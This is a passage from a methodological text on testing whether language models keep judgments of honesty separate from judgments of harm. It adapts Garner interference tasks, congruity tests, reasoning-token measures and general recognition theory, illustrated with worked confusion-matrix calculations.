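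A redundancy gain is weaker evidence of integrality than interference is. Ashby and Maddox, whose argument Burns also reports, point out that a sensible participant would use the second dimension whenever it helped, even if the two were perfectly separable. A model that learned from the earlier trials in a correlated block could do the same. Many recent studies of people leave out the correlated condition.

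### What can replace reaction time

The time a model takes to reply depends on hardware and server load, so it is a poor measure of an item's difficulty. Error rates are the simplest substitute and work with any model, but they are less useful when a strong model answers nearly every item correctly in every condition. Refusals also complicate error rates, especially with moral content, because a refusal is not a wrong judgment. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (Cohen and Kincaid, 2026) handles refusals by first estimating how often a model gives a valid answer, and then comparing accuracy among the valid answers only.

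The *log-probability margin* is more sensitive than accuracy. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the margin is the natural logarithm of the correct answer's probability minus that of the wrong answer's probability. Suppose a model gives "honest" 98% and "deceptive" 2% for the honest, low-harm version of the story, but 90% and 10% for the honest, high-harm version. Accuracy is the same because the model is right both times, but the margin falls from 3.9 to 2.2.

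*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* tested Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, with a prompt that redefined "doctor" as "forest" and then asked for a word related to "doctor". The margin between the correct answer, "forest", and the distractor, "hospital", was 8.03. It was 16.78 when the prompt gave the same new meaning to the more neutral word "class". The usual meaning of "doctor" therefore reduced the margin by 8.75 points. The model still favoured "forest" by about 3,000 to one, so a count of errors would not have shown the interference.

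Calculating margins requires access to the model's probabilities, which developers of closed models often don't provide. Models can also favour an answer label whatever it stands for. *CogBattery* had 51 models place bets by choosing A or B, and swapped the meanings of the letters halfway through. Thirty of the models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time. An evaluator should therefore run every item twice, with the labels swapped the second time.

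### Reasoning tokens and human response times

Reasoning tokens are the closest equivalent to thinking time, and several studies have compared them with human response times. The most relevant is Davidson (2026), *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, because it concerns value judgments with no correct answer. In the experiment, 1,854 American adults each saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate-speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs: o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Gemma 4 26B, Kimi-VL 16B and Qwen 3.5 9B.

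Some choices were harder because both posts contained the same slur, or neither contained one. People took 31% longer to choose between these pairs. The models also wrote more reasoning, from 51% more for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 306% more for Qwen 3.5 9B. A separate analysis of 200 of Gemini's reasoning summaries suggests that it wrote more because it considered other features of the posts. For these pairs, the summaries mentioned the topic more often (95% of the time, against 78% for other pairs), as well as replies and likes.

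For single decisions, the time people took correlated only weakly with the number of tokens the model used, at .15 to .19. When Davidson averaged the decisions for each of the 28 combinations of slurs, the correlations rose to between .85 and .93. Averaging over random groups of decisions did not raise the correlations, so averaging alone does not explain the increase. Token counts therefore seem to be a good guide to which kinds of case are difficult, though a poor one for any single decision. That suits Garner's measures, which compare averages over many trials.

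This result may not apply to a Garner test, for two reasons. First, the effect in a Garner test may be much smaller. In Burns's experiment with colours, people took 454 milliseconds in the baseline condition and 511 in filtering, an increase of 13%. Second, Davidson made the relevant quality, offensiveness, harder to compare, while Garner interference comes from a quality the participant should ignore. Other research that Davidson cites is closer on this second point. It found that reasoning models use more tokens on information that conflicts with common associations, which resembles a congruity effect.

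Davidson also reports earlier work by de Varda and colleagues, who found correlations of .34 to .89 between how long people took and how many tokens models used on seven kinds of reasoning problem. In Arthur (2026), *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, 120 people and several models chose the better of two explanations for a pair of events. The correlations for the seven reasoning models ranged from .23 to .55 after adjusting for prompt length. The adjustment mattered because people's times correlated at .67 with item length.

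An evaluator may also need to run each item many times. In Arthur's results, the correlation for GPT-OSS-20B was .41 with one run per item. Averaging 25 runs, with some randomness in the model's word choice, raised it to .55, and the estimate stabilized only after 19 runs.

Models don't always use more tokens on items that people find harder. In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) asked people and models which of two options was closer in meaning to a given word, where the word or the options were invented Italian-sounding strings. The number of tokens that o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 used had no consistent relation to how hard people found the items. These choices depend on quick impressions of how a word looks or sounds, so there may be little to reason about. The same could be true of Mara's story, where the text states her real reason outright.

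Critics also question whether token counts measure difficulty. A model may have learned from its training examples to write more about problems that look hard, or it may write text that has little to do with how it reaches its answer. Davidson replies that the length of the reasoning can track difficulty even if the reasoning isn't a faithful record. Models may also write more about stories in which more happens, but this doesn't bias the comparison between the baseline and filtering tasks. Both contain the same four versions, so any extra text about the tenant's winter in the car adds equally to both averages.

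Reasoning could also hide the effect an evaluator is looking for. In the *Value Entanglement* experiments, step-by-step reasoning largely removed the influence of morality on grammar ratings. A model might therefore judge every version correctly and show interference only in its token count when it reasons, but show interference in its margins when it doesn't. It makes sense to test the model with and without reasoning.

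### Why separate prompts always give zero interference

Evaluators usually send each item to a model in a fresh conversation, so that earlier items can't affect the answer. This is a serious problem for a Garner test because the model receives the same text for the honest, low-harm version in the baseline and filtering conditions, so its probabilities for each answer are the same in both.

The four versions have average costs a (honest, low harm), b (deceptive, low harm), c (honest, high harm) and d (deceptive, high harm). The two baseline blocks average (a + b)/2 and (c + d)/2, so the baseline mean is (a + b + c + d)/4. The filtering block contains all four versions equally often, so it has the same mean, as do the two correlated blocks together. Interference and redundancy gain are therefore both zero by construction, even for a model that can't distinguish honesty from harm.

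The test could produce a false positive if the evaluator ran only the correlated block in which honesty goes with low harm. That block's mean is (a + d)/2, so the apparent redundancy gain is (b + c − a − d)/4, which is half the congruity effect. With the invented figures of 240 and 280 tokens, the evaluator would report a gain of 20 tokens that the block did not cause.

Real results will also differ a little from zero by chance. Chen and colleagues ran each experiment three times, and GPT-4o gave the same answer every time on only 32% to 60% of the items, even with the setting meant to minimise randomness. Some of the variation may come from the order of the items, which they reshuffled for each run. An evaluator can measure this noise by running the baseline condition twice and comparing the results.

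The problem arises because people's interference depends partly on what they have just seen. In *Sequential Effects in the Garner Tasks*, Lin and Little (2017) tested about 200 students on either an integral or a separable pair of dimensions. With the integral pair, brightness and saturation, people in the filtering condition responded fastest when the same colour appeared twice in a row, and markedly slower when the irrelevant dimension had changed since the last trial. With the separable pair, the previous trial made little or no difference.

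Congruity effects don't require a history of earlier items, because the conflict is within a single item. In *Garner and Congruence Effects in the Speeded Classification of Bimodal Signals*, Patching and Quinlan (2002) had people classify sounds and lights that appeared together. Congruity effects occurred whatever the attentional demands of the task, but Garner interference occurred only when people had to divide their attention and were judging the sounds. An evaluator who uses fresh conversations can therefore still measure congruity effects, but should not call them Garner interference or treat them as a substitute for it.

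### Putting the block into the prompt

To measure Garner interference, the evaluator has to give the model a history of earlier trials. One way is to put, say, 24 trials in the prompt and then ask about a final item that is the same in every condition. In a baseline history, every story has the same level of harm as the final one, while in a filtering history the level of harm varies. If the model's margin on the final item is 3.0 after the baseline history and 2.4 after the filtering history, the interference is 0.6.

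The earlier trials should use different stories. If Mara's story had already appeared with its answer, the model could repeat that answer without judging anything. Burns notes that people have a similar shortcut in baseline blocks, which have only two items and two responses. They can repeat their last response if the item is the same and switch if it has changed.

The histories also need to match in length, in the number of honest and deceptive stories, and in the last few answers, since a model may repeat a recent answer. Length matters because long conversations can harm performance by themselves. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) gave six open-weight models a card-sorting game with 102 cards in one conversation. Every model became less accurate as the conversation grew. The sorting rule changed several times, so length may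 not be the only cause. Still, a block of 24 stories is long enough to raise the same concern.

A harder problem is that a model can learn from examples in its prompt. A filtering history with correct answers contains stories in which honest people cause serious harm and liars cause little, so the model can learn from it that harm is irrelevant to the question. It can't learn this from a baseline history. The model might then judge honesty better in the filtering task than in the baseline task, and the interference would be negative even if honesty and harm were integral. The evaluator can check for this by running the same histories without answers. If the negative interference disappears, the model was probably learning the rule from the answers.

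This design relies on argument to extend Garner's procedure from people to language models. Earlier items could affect a model differently than they affect people, so a result from such a test would need other supporting evidence, such as congruity effects and ratings of the same stories.

### What Stroop and flanker tests have found

Most existing interference tests on language models compare items that conflict with items that match, so they measure congruity effects. In the *CogBattery* Stroop test described earlier, conflict lowered the accuracy of the 54 open-weight models by 32 percentage points more than it lowered people's. For the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the extra drop was only 4.3 points (95% interval −3.1 to 14.2), so those models may not differ from people.

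*CogBattery* also includes a *flanker* test, in which the participant reports the direction of the middle arrow in a row and ignores its neighbours. When the neighbours pointed the other way, the error rate rose by 12.5 points for models and 5.9 for people, a difference that was not statistically reliable. But only 18 of the models did better than chance when all the arrows pointed the same way. Among those 18, the rise was 31.9 points larger than in people. Models that couldn't do the task had little accuracy to lose, so including them hid the interference in the others. An evaluator should therefore check that a model can judge honesty in the baseline condition before testing it for interference.

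High accuracy on matching items is not enough for this check, because a model that misunderstood the Stroop task and always read out the word would get every matching item right and every conflicting item wrong. Likewise, a model that reported harm whenever the question was about honesty would get all of Mara's congruent versions right. A neutral version would help detect this error. The story could end before the tenant's fate is revealed, so that the model has only honesty to judge.

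De Langis and colleagues used a flanker test with letters, in which the participant learns a response for each letter and applies it only to the middle one. The six models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families, were nearly perfect when all the letters had the same response. When the outer letters had a different response from the middle one, the models scored only about 40% to 60%, while people typically score 93% to 96%. Even the models' correct answers tended to have a lower probability when the letters conflicted. Models with 70 and 72 billion parameters had the same difficulty, so size does not remove interference on every task. The researchers suggest that the models may also have had trouble identifying the middle letter.

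The wording of the question can matter as much as the conflict. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) showed models pictures of colour words and asked, "What color is the word in this image?" The question could mean the ink colour or the colour that the word names. Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct named the ink colour perfectly when the two matched. When they differed, its accuracy depended strongly on the prompt, rising to 60% when the researchers asked for a single colour word. "Was Mara's answer honest?" is similarly ambiguous because a reader could take it to mean "Did she behave decently?", so "Did Mara give her real reason?" is safer.

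Cohen and Kincaid tested more recent closed models with a version of the Implicit Association Test, in which a participant sorts words into paired categories, such as "male or career" and "female or family". Pairings that went against the stereotype lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 8.6 percentage points for gender and career and by 2.0 for gender and science. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 1.7 and 0.2, and those for GPT-5 were 0.4 and 0.1, too small to distinguish from zero. More than 98% of responses were valid, so refusals can't explain the differences.

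All of these models are older than the strongest ones of December 2026. If interference has continued to decline, error rates on simple items will probably show little or none of it in current models. We would then need harder items, margins and token counts to tell whether honesty and harm are separable or the test is too easy. The associations in these tests are also not moral dimensions, so harm could still affect the honesty judgments of a model that does well on them.

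### Does the extra dimension matter, or just the number of items?

Researchers disagree about what Garner interference means, even in people. In a filtering block, unlike a baseline block, the irrelevant dimension varies and there are four different items instead of two. People may slow down only because they have more items to keep track of. If so, as Burns points out, interference would reveal little about any particular pair of dimensions. In several mathematical models of the task, the slowdown does come largely from the number of items, because having more items makes each one less predictable or leaves a weaker memory of it.

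Dyson and Quinlan (2010), in *Decomposing the Garner interference paradigm*, tried to separate these causes by looking at the order of trials. Let F be the mean time in filtering, B the mean time in baseline, and S the mean time on those filtering trials where the irrelevant dimension is the same as on the trial before. Then:

F − B = (F − S) + (S − B)

F − S measures the effect of irrelevant variation, because it depends on trials where the irrelevant dimension has just changed. S − B measures the effect of having more items. If B is 450 milliseconds, S is 490 and F is 510, irrelevant variation accounts for 20 of the 60 milliseconds of interference, and the number of items accounts for the other 40.

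Dyson and Quinlan applied this to the pitch, loudness and location of sounds. They concluded that the effect of having more items was unavoidable, but the effect of irrelevant variation was not. Lin and Little found both effects for brightness and saturation, with the number of items contributing more. They found neither effect for their separable pair, although its filtering blocks also had four items. Having more items is therefore not enough to cause interference, which also depends on the kind of dimensions.

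Burns objects that the split is imperfect, because irrelevant variation could affect people throughout a filtering block, even on trials where no irrelevant dimension has just changed. His control keeps the number of items at four but adds a second irrelevant dimension. In ordinary filtering, people might sort four colours by hue while brightness varies. In *correlated filtering*, brightness and saturation vary together, so every dark colour might be strongly saturated and every light one weakly saturated.

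Thirty students took part. Their average times were 454 milliseconds in baseline, 511 in filtering and 530 in correlated filtering, and accuracy fell from 94.5% to 92.2% and then 91.2%. The extra 19 milliseconds in correlated filtering can't come from a larger number of items, but they could come from similarity, because colours that call for the same response differ more from one another when two irrelevant dimensions vary. Burns accepts that one existing model could explain the result in this way.

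His earlier thesis, however, used colours with the same values, as well as faces, and found that adding a second irrelevant dimension often improved performance. *The nature of Garner interference* (Niv, Moran and Algom, 2022) introduced a different control, the "Roving Baseline" condition. Its experiments suggested that irrelevant variation causes the interference, and found no evidence that the number of items matters. Irrelevant variation probably causes interference in people, but how much the number of items adds is unsettled.

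Evaluators of language models can avoid part of this problem by using a different story in every trial, so that 24-trial baseline and filtering histories both contain 24 items. The filtering history still has four kinds of story and the baseline only two, so a version of Burns's control would also be useful. Mara and the other characters could be polite in every low-harm story and rude in every high-harm one, so that both harm and politeness vary but there are still four kinds of story. If honesty then proved harder for the model to judge than in ordinary filtering, the number of kinds could not explain the difference, but the greater variety among the stories could.

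## Fitting general recognition theory to a model's answers

Suppose a language model reads stories like Mara's and labels each of her statements honest or deceptive. In this invented example, when harm is low, it labels 23% of the honest statements deceptive and 77% of the deceptive ones. When harm is high, the figures rise to 40% and 89%. Harm could have changed how dishonest the statements seem to the model, or only how much evidence it needs to label one deceptive.

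Signal detection theory can describe both possibilities. It treats the impression of dishonesty as a number that varies from story to story in a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 1. The model says "deceptive" whenever the number exceeds a cut-off, the *criterion*. Suppose that at low harm the impressions average 0 for honest statements and 1.5 for deceptive ones, and the criterion is 0.75. High harm could lower the criterion to 0.25, or it could raise both averages by 0.5 without changing the criterion. Either way, the model would call 40% of honest statements and 89% of deceptive ones "deceptive", and Garner interference could result.

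Anyone who uses the honesty score needs to know which change occurred. If only the criterion moved, the model still registers how dishonest a statement is, and clearer instructions might correct its labels. If the impressions moved, the score partly measures harm.

General recognition theory (GRT), in which the participant judges two dimensions together, can't resolve this example without a further assumption. But it makes that assumption explicit, and it separates some other cases that a single yes-or-no question can't distinguish.

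### From an item to an answer

The usual experiment is the *2 × 2 identification task*, in which the participant sees one item at a time and says which of four kinds it is. Here A is honesty, with levels A₁ (honest) and A₂ (deceptive), and B is harm, with levels B₁ (low) and B₂ (high). A₂B₁ is a deceptive statement in a low-harm story, and a₂b₁ is the answer "deceptive, low harm".

Ashby and Soto's *Multidimensional Signal Detection Theory* assumes that every mental state is noisy and that every action requires a decision. Each reading of an item produces a pair of numbers, x for how dishonest the statement seems and y for how harmful the outcome seems. Over many readings, the pairs for one kind of item, AᵢBⱼ, form a cloud of points. Most applications assume that this cloud follows a bivariate normal distribution, fᵢⱼ(x, y), with a mean and a variance on each dimension and a correlation ρ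 between the two.

Lines called *decision bounds* divide the plane into four regions, one for each answer. The probability of an answer is the share of the cloud that falls in its region:

P(aₖbₗ | AᵢBⱼ) = ∬ fᵢⱼ(x, y) dx dy, taken over the region for aₖbₗ

The theory then defines three ways in which the two dimensions can be independent.

*Perceptual independence* is a property of one kind of item. Write gᵢⱼ(x) for the distribution of x alone and hᵢⱼ(y) for the distribution of y alone. Perceptual independence holds for AᵢBⱼ if, for all x and y,

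fᵢⱼ(x, y) = gᵢⱼ(x) · hᵢⱼ(y)

With normal distributions, perceptual independence means that ρ = 0. It fails for the deceptive, low-harm stories if the ones that seem more deceptive than average also tend to seem more harmful than average.

*Perceptual separability* compares different kinds of item. Honesty is perceptually separable from harm if, for all x,

g₁₁(x) = g₁₂(x) and g₂₁(x) = g₂₂(x)

In other words, honest statements seem equally honest whether or not the tenant suffers, and deceptive ones seem equally deceptive. This can fail because harm shifts the average impression of honesty or changes its spread. *Logical-rules and the classification of integral dimensions* (Blunden, Wang and colleagues, 2015) calls these failures "mean shift" and "variance shift" integrality.

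*Decisional separability* is a property of the bounds. It holds for honesty if the participant says "deceptive" whenever x exceeds a fixed criterion, whatever the value of y. The bound is then a vertical line when x is on the horizontal axis. If the line tilts, the amount of dishonesty needed for a "deceptive" answer depends on how harmful the story seems.

Either kind of separability can be asymmetric, holding for harm but failing for honesty.

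### Three statistics

The evaluator counts the answers in a *confusion matrix*, with a row for each kind of item and a column for each answer. Adding two columns gives the answers on one dimension. For example, the number of "deceptive" answers is the number of a₂b₁ answers plus the number of a₂b₂ answers.

*Marginal response invariance* holds for honesty if the participant recognises each level of honesty equally often at both levels of harm:

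P(aᵢ | AᵢB₁) = P(aᵢ | AᵢB₂), for i = 1 and i = 2

If honesty is both perceptually and decisionally separable from harm, this equality must hold. If it does not hold, at least one kind of separability fails, but the equality alone does not show which.

*Marginal d′* measures how well the participant tells honest statements from deceptive ones at a given level of harm. Let H be the proportion of deceptive statements labelled deceptive, and F the proportion of honest statements labelled deceptive. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

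d′ = z(H) − z(F)

which is the distance between the two average impressions. Different values of d′ at low and high harm are evidence against perceptual separability. Equal values don't prove it. In the opening example d′ is 1.5 at both levels, even if harm has raised both averages.

The criterion also has a formula. Ashby and Soto measure it from the centre of the deceptive cloud:

c = z(1 − H)

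*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* instead measures the criterion from the midpoint between the two averages, with c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. If perceptual separability holds and c changes with harm, decisional separability has failed. If perceptual separability fails, we can't infer anything about the decision from a change in c, because the midpoint may have moved.

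None of these statistics depends on the order of the items, so an evaluator can collect the answers in separate conversations. Doing so would force Garner interference to zero.

### A confusion matrix worked by hand

*Testing Separability and Independence of Perceptual Dimensions with General Recognition Theory* (Soto, Zheng and colleagues, 2017) introduces grtools, a free software package that runs these analyses. The tutorial includes simulated data for an imaginary experiment with faces that are happy or sad and male or female. The table below uses the same numbers but relabels emotion as honesty and gender as harm. The data do not come from a language model.

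| Item | "Honest, low harm" | "Deceptive, low harm" | "Honest, high harm" | "Deceptive, high harm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, low harm | 140 | 36 | 34 | 40 |
| Deceptive, low harm | 89 | 91 | 4 | 66 |
| Honest, high harm | 85 | 5 | 90 | 70 |
| Deceptive, high harm | 20 | 59 | 8 | 163 |

Each row adds up to 250. In an earlier version of the tutorial, Soto, Zheng and colleagues (2016) printed the last number in the first row as 30, which must be a misprint because the results they report require 40.

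To find d′ for honesty at low harm, take the first two rows. The participant said "deceptive" for 91 + 66 = 157 of the 250 deceptive statements and for 36 + 40 = 76 of the 250 honest ones. So H = 0.628 and F = 0.304, and

d′ = z(0.628) − z(0.304) = 0.33 + 0.51 = 0.84

At high harm, H = (59 + 163)/250 = 0.888 and F = (5 + 70)/250 = 0.300, so d′ = 1.22 + 0.52 = 1.74. The same method gives d′ for harm, with "high harm" as the answer to count:

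| Judged dimension | Level of the other dimension | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Low harm | 0.628 | 0.304 | 0.84 | −0.33 |
| Honesty | High harm | 0.888 | 0.300 | 1.74 | −1.22 |
| Harm | Honest | 0.640 | 0.296 | 0.89 | −0.36 |
| Harm | Deceptive | 0.684 | 0.280 | 1.06 | −0.48 |

To test whether two values of d′ differ by more than chance, divide their difference by its standard error. The squared standard error of each d′ is

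s² = F(1 − F) / (n · φ(z(F))²) + H(1 − H) / (n · φ(z(H))²)

where n is the number of trials per item and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. For honesty, the two values of s² are 0.013 and 0.018, so the test statistic is −0.90/√0.031, or −5.09 before rounding. Chance would almost never produce so large a value. For harm the statistic is −1.01 (p = .31), so the difference between 0.89 and 1.06 could easily be chance.

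The test of marginal response invariance gives the same result. The participant recognised honest statements about equally often at low and high harm (69.6% and 70.0%), but recognised deceptive ones much more often at high harm (88.8%, compared with 62.8% at low harm).

The software reports that honesty is not perceptually separable from harm, and that harm may be perceptually and decisionally separable from honesty, where "may" indicates weak evidence. It leaves open whether honesty is decisionally separable from harm, although c changes from −0.33 to −1.22. The false-alarm rates (F) of 0.304 and 0.300 place the criterion 0.51 and 0.52 standard deviations above the average honest statement, so the participant could have used a single criterion throughout. If the deceptive statements seemed more deceptive at high harm, c would change anyway, because Ashby and Soto's formula measures it from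 the centre of the deceptive cloud.

The first row also provides evidence about perceptual independence. The participant got honesty right in 69.6% of these trials and harm right in 70.4%. If the two answers were unrelated, both would be right in 49% of trials, but both were right in 56%. In all four rows, the participant answered "deceptive" and "high harm" together more often than chance would produce. If decisional separability holds on both dimensions, perceptual independence must have failed.

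A more thorough method is to fit the whole matrix at once. The software tries 12 versions of the theory with different restrictions and compares them by the Akaike information criterion, −2 log L + 2m, where L is the probability of the data under the fitted version and m is its number of adjustable parameters. Lower is better, so extra parameters help only if they improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty for adding them. The software also adds a correction for small samples. In the best version for these data, harm is perceptually separable from honesty, honesty is not perceptually separable from harm, and all four clouds have the same positive correlation. But all 12 versions assume decisional separability, so the comparison can't test it.

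### How often the tests get it right

In *Identifying Sources of Configurality in Three Face Processing Tasks*, Mestry, Menneer and colleagues (2012) checked the tests on simulated data with known faults. They generated 1,000 matrices for each fault, with 250 responses to each kind of item, and counted how often the marginal statistics indicated a failure.

| True state of the simulated data | Reported failures of perceptual separability | Reported failures of decisional separability |
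|---|---|---|
| No fault | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| d′ of 2 at one level and 2.5 at the other | 57.8% | 23.4% |
| d′ of 2 and 3 | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| Tilted bound, criterion of 0 and 0.25 | 2.1% | 60.9% |
| Tilted bound, criterion of 0 and 0.5 | 2.4% | 97.3% |

With 250 responses per item, the tests reliably detect large differences but miss many moderate ones, and they often misclassify a moderate difference in perception as a difference in decision. They missed every correlation within an item's perceptual distribution, even at ±0.5.

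An alternative method, based on probit regression, found correlations of that size in 71% to 94% of cases. However, when the only fault was a tilted bound with criteria of 0 and 0.5, it reported false correlations in at least 76% of the matrices. A participant's tilted decision rule can therefore look like a correlation in what they perceive.

### Where a language model's noise comes from

GRT assumes a noisy impression followed by a fixed decision rule, whereas a language model's activations are the same each time it receives the same prompt, apart from small numerical differences. The randomness enters afterwards, when the software draws an answer from the model's probabilities. If a model gives "honest, low harm" a probability of 56%, then 250 draws will contain about 140 such answers, as in the first row of the worked example. An evaluator could fit a cloud of impressions to those draws,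 even though they all came from nearly identical activations.

The fit would not reveal the mistake. *Statistical Decision Theory* notes that in sorting tasks with a straight bound, the data determine only the sum of the noise in the impression and the noise in the criterion. An evaluator who wants the clouds to describe impressions therefore has to get the variation from the items and fix the decision rule by taking the model's most probable answer each time.

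Paraphrase is one source of variation. If the evaluator rewords Mara's story 250 times, each cloud shows how much the wording alters the model's impression of a single event. A positive correlation would mean that wordings that make Mara sound more deceptive also tend to make the tenant's situation sound worse. The result would apply only to Mara's story, or perhaps to evictions generally.

Using 250 different stories makes the result more general but the correlations harder to interpret. Writers may give the boldest lies the worst outcomes, even within the high-harm stories. The cloud would then tilt because of the stories, even if the model separated honesty from harm well. Human ratings of each story would help reveal this. The significance test above assumes that the answers are independent, which isn't true when each story appears in four versions. The evaluator can instead resample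 whole stories, keeping each story's four versions together, to see how much the results vary.

The shape of the clouds also needs checking. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three language models on factual questions in 168,000 trials. The usual formula for d′ assumes the two bell curves are equally wide. Equal widths would give a value of 1 on Cacioli's measure, but the instruction-tuned models scored 0.52 to 0.63, compared with about 0.80 for human recognition memory.

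Unequal widths can create a false difference in d′. Suppose the impressions of honest statements average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and those of deceptive statements average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1.67, which corresponds to a value of 0.6 on Cacioli's measure. The formula gives d′ = 0.9 with a criterion of 0 and d′ = 1.3 with a criterion of 1. Only the criterion has moved, but the evaluator would conclude that harm changed the model's impressions. To avoid this, the evaluator can collect confidence ratings, or the model's probabilities where available, and estimate the two widths separately.

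Cacioli also found that temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, changes sensitivity as well as the criterion. Evaluators therefore can't use temperature to move the criterion alone.

It also matters whether the question asks for one answer or two. Mestry and colleagues asked for two answers on every trial, one for each feature of a face. If a language model gives two answers in turn, the first becomes part of the input for the second, so answering "deceptive" might make "high harm" more likely. A single choice among four labels avoids this if the evaluator rotates the labels.

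### Why the model has to make mistakes

Only the errors in a confusion matrix give information about how the dimensions interact. Soto and colleagues recommend items that each participant gets wrong about 25% to 35% of the time, and they exclude participants who are nearly perfect or who are guessing.

An invented example shows how making no errors on one type of statement can inflate d′. A model labels 250 honest and 250 deceptive statements at each level of harm. It mislabels one honest statement at each level, one deceptive statement at low harm, and no deceptive statements at high harm. At low harm, d′ = z(0.996) − z(0.004) = 5.3. At high harm, the hit rate H is 1 and z(1) is infinite, so grtools replaces 1 with 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, which makes d′ about 9.0. One answer therefore changes d′ by 3.7. The log-linear correction, which *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in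 LLM Safety* uses, adds half an answer to each count and one to each total. It shrinks the difference to about 0.4, but it can't replace the information that more errors would provide.

The strongest models of December 2026 would probably identify the original four versions of Mara's story without a mistake, so the evaluator needs borderline items. Mara might say that "family" need the flat, which is true because the nephew is her family, but the tenant will probably assume she means the owner's family. For harm, the evaluator could use the milder outcome of a month on a friend's sofa.

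People may disagree about whether Mara's remark is a lie, as they do about most borderline items. The theory can still be applied if the remark has two levels that differ in a known way, such as whether Mara names the wrong family or merely lets the tenant assume it. At each level, her words should be identical in the low-harm and high-harm versions. Otherwise d′ could rise at high harm just because the lies were more blatant there.

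Another option is to write a series of items that runs from plain truth to outright lie. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) does something similar to study when language models choose to act. It scores each question for the strength of the evidence and plots how often a model says yes against that score. The slope of the curve corresponds to d′, and the point where the curve crosses from no to yes corresponds to c. For Mara's story, the evaluator would draw one curve for low harm and one for high harm. A shift in the crossing point with no change in slope would reproduce the opening example, where the criterion or the impressions may have moved.

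### Base rates and the criterion

A model may have a good reason to use a different criterion when harm is high. If people who cause serious harm lie about it more often, serious harm in a story is evidence that the person is lying, even if the statement seems no more dishonest. Evaluators can try to remove this reason by telling the model that exactly half the statements are deceptive at each level of harm.

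*Represented but misread* (2026) shows that such a statement can have a large effect. Language models, including Apertus, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 12B, judged whether texts were written by AI, and the stated share of AI texts was changed from 20% to 80%. Across 72 comparisons, the criterion moved by 1.19 on average, while d′ changed by only 0.14. The criterion moved in 48 comparisons, always towards "AI". In the other 24 it did not change, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer whatever share the prompt stated.

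The separation between criterion and sensitivity (d′) was good but imperfect. d′ changed by a statistically reliable amount in 28 of the 72 comparisons. In the 14 comparisons where the answers were never that one-sided, the criterion changed reliably in all 14 and d′ in only three. These results support treating the two as different quantities in language models. They also mean that the criterion depends on both the model and its prompt, so an evaluator should report the prompt's exact wording.

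If stating equal base rates removed the effect of harm on Mara's honesty labels, a change in the criterion would be the more likely explanation, though not a certain one, because instructions can also change how a model processes the story.

### One set of answers, two explanations

Silbert and Thomas proved in 2013 that in the 2 × 2 task, any version of the theory with straight, tilted bounds predicts exactly the same answers as some version with upright bounds. A failure of decisional separability can therefore always be redescribed as a failure in perception, even with perfect clouds and unlimited data.

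Suppose a model's impressions of dishonesty, x, do not depend on harm at all. Its impressions of harm, y, average 0 in low-harm stories and 2 in high-harm ones. It calls a statement deceptive if

x + 0.25y > 0.75

Perceptual separability holds here, but decisional separability fails because a harmful story needs less dishonesty to cross the decision line. The same model can be described with a new quantity, x′ = x + 0.25y. The rule becomes x′ > 0.75, which ignores y, so decisional separability now holds. But x′ averages 0.5 higher in high-harm stories than in low-harm ones, so perceptual separability fails. Every answer stays the same because the two rules are arithmetically identical. The new description also adds a positive correlation between x′ and y in all four clouds, because x′ includes 0.25y.

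In general, rotating the plane and then shearing it (slanting it sideways) will straighten any pair of tilted bounds. The reverse is not always possible, because many models in which perceptual separability fails have no equivalent model in which it holds.

In the worked example, the best-fitting version had a shared positive correlation and upright bounds, but a version with no correlations and tilted bounds fits equally well. The data therefore don't show that the participant perceived deception and harm as linked.

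The full theory also has too many parameters to fit without restrictions. It has 20 adjustable parameters, but a 4 × 4 confusion matrix provides only 12 independent numbers, since each row has a fixed total.

### Proposed remedies

*Statistical Decision Theory* calls the problem "not catastrophic". The twin describes the participant as attending to a different dimension, such as x′, and other evidence sometimes rules this out. Research on vision shows that people treat the width and the angle of stripes as basic dimensions, so researchers can set aside a twin that mixes them. No comparable evidence exists for honesty and harm, in people or in language models. Researchers can look for it in a language model's activations, as the next section describes.

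Another remedy is to use three levels of each dimension. The statements could be true, misleading or false, and the harm could be absent, moderate or severe. The matrix then has 72 independent numbers for fitting 49 parameters. Few researchers do this with people, who have to learn nine answers and may need several days of training. A language model needs no such training, so a 3 × 3 test would be much easier to run.

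Ashby and Soto argue that the extra bounds usually solve the problem, because no single transformation can straighten two bounds that aren't parallel. In *Identifiability and testability in GRT with Individual Differences*, Silbert and Thomas reply that two such bounds must cross somewhere. Beyond that point, an item would count as above the higher criterion and below the lower one, which is impossible. If the bounds are parallel, the original problem returns. The objection does not seem decisive, because the crossing may lie far from any real item. Even so, a 3 × 3 test would rely on small differences in angle between the bounds.

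Some methods of checking decisional separability in people don't work for language models. For example, swapping the positions of the response buttons hurts people's performance more if decisional separability has failed, so a block of trials with swapped buttons can test for this failure. But a language model has no learned hand movements to disrupt, and it may be biased towards particular labels for reasons unrelated to decisional separability.

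As a remedy, Soto and colleagues recommend *GRT with individual differences*, or GRT-wIND. It fits the data from all participants together and assumes that they share the same four clouds, apart from differences in how much attention they pay to each dimension. Each participant has their own bounds. If those bounds tilt by different amounts, no single transformation can straighten them all, so the model no longer has a twin. The method needs at least three participants, because N participants provide 12N numbers to estimate 16 + 6N parameters.

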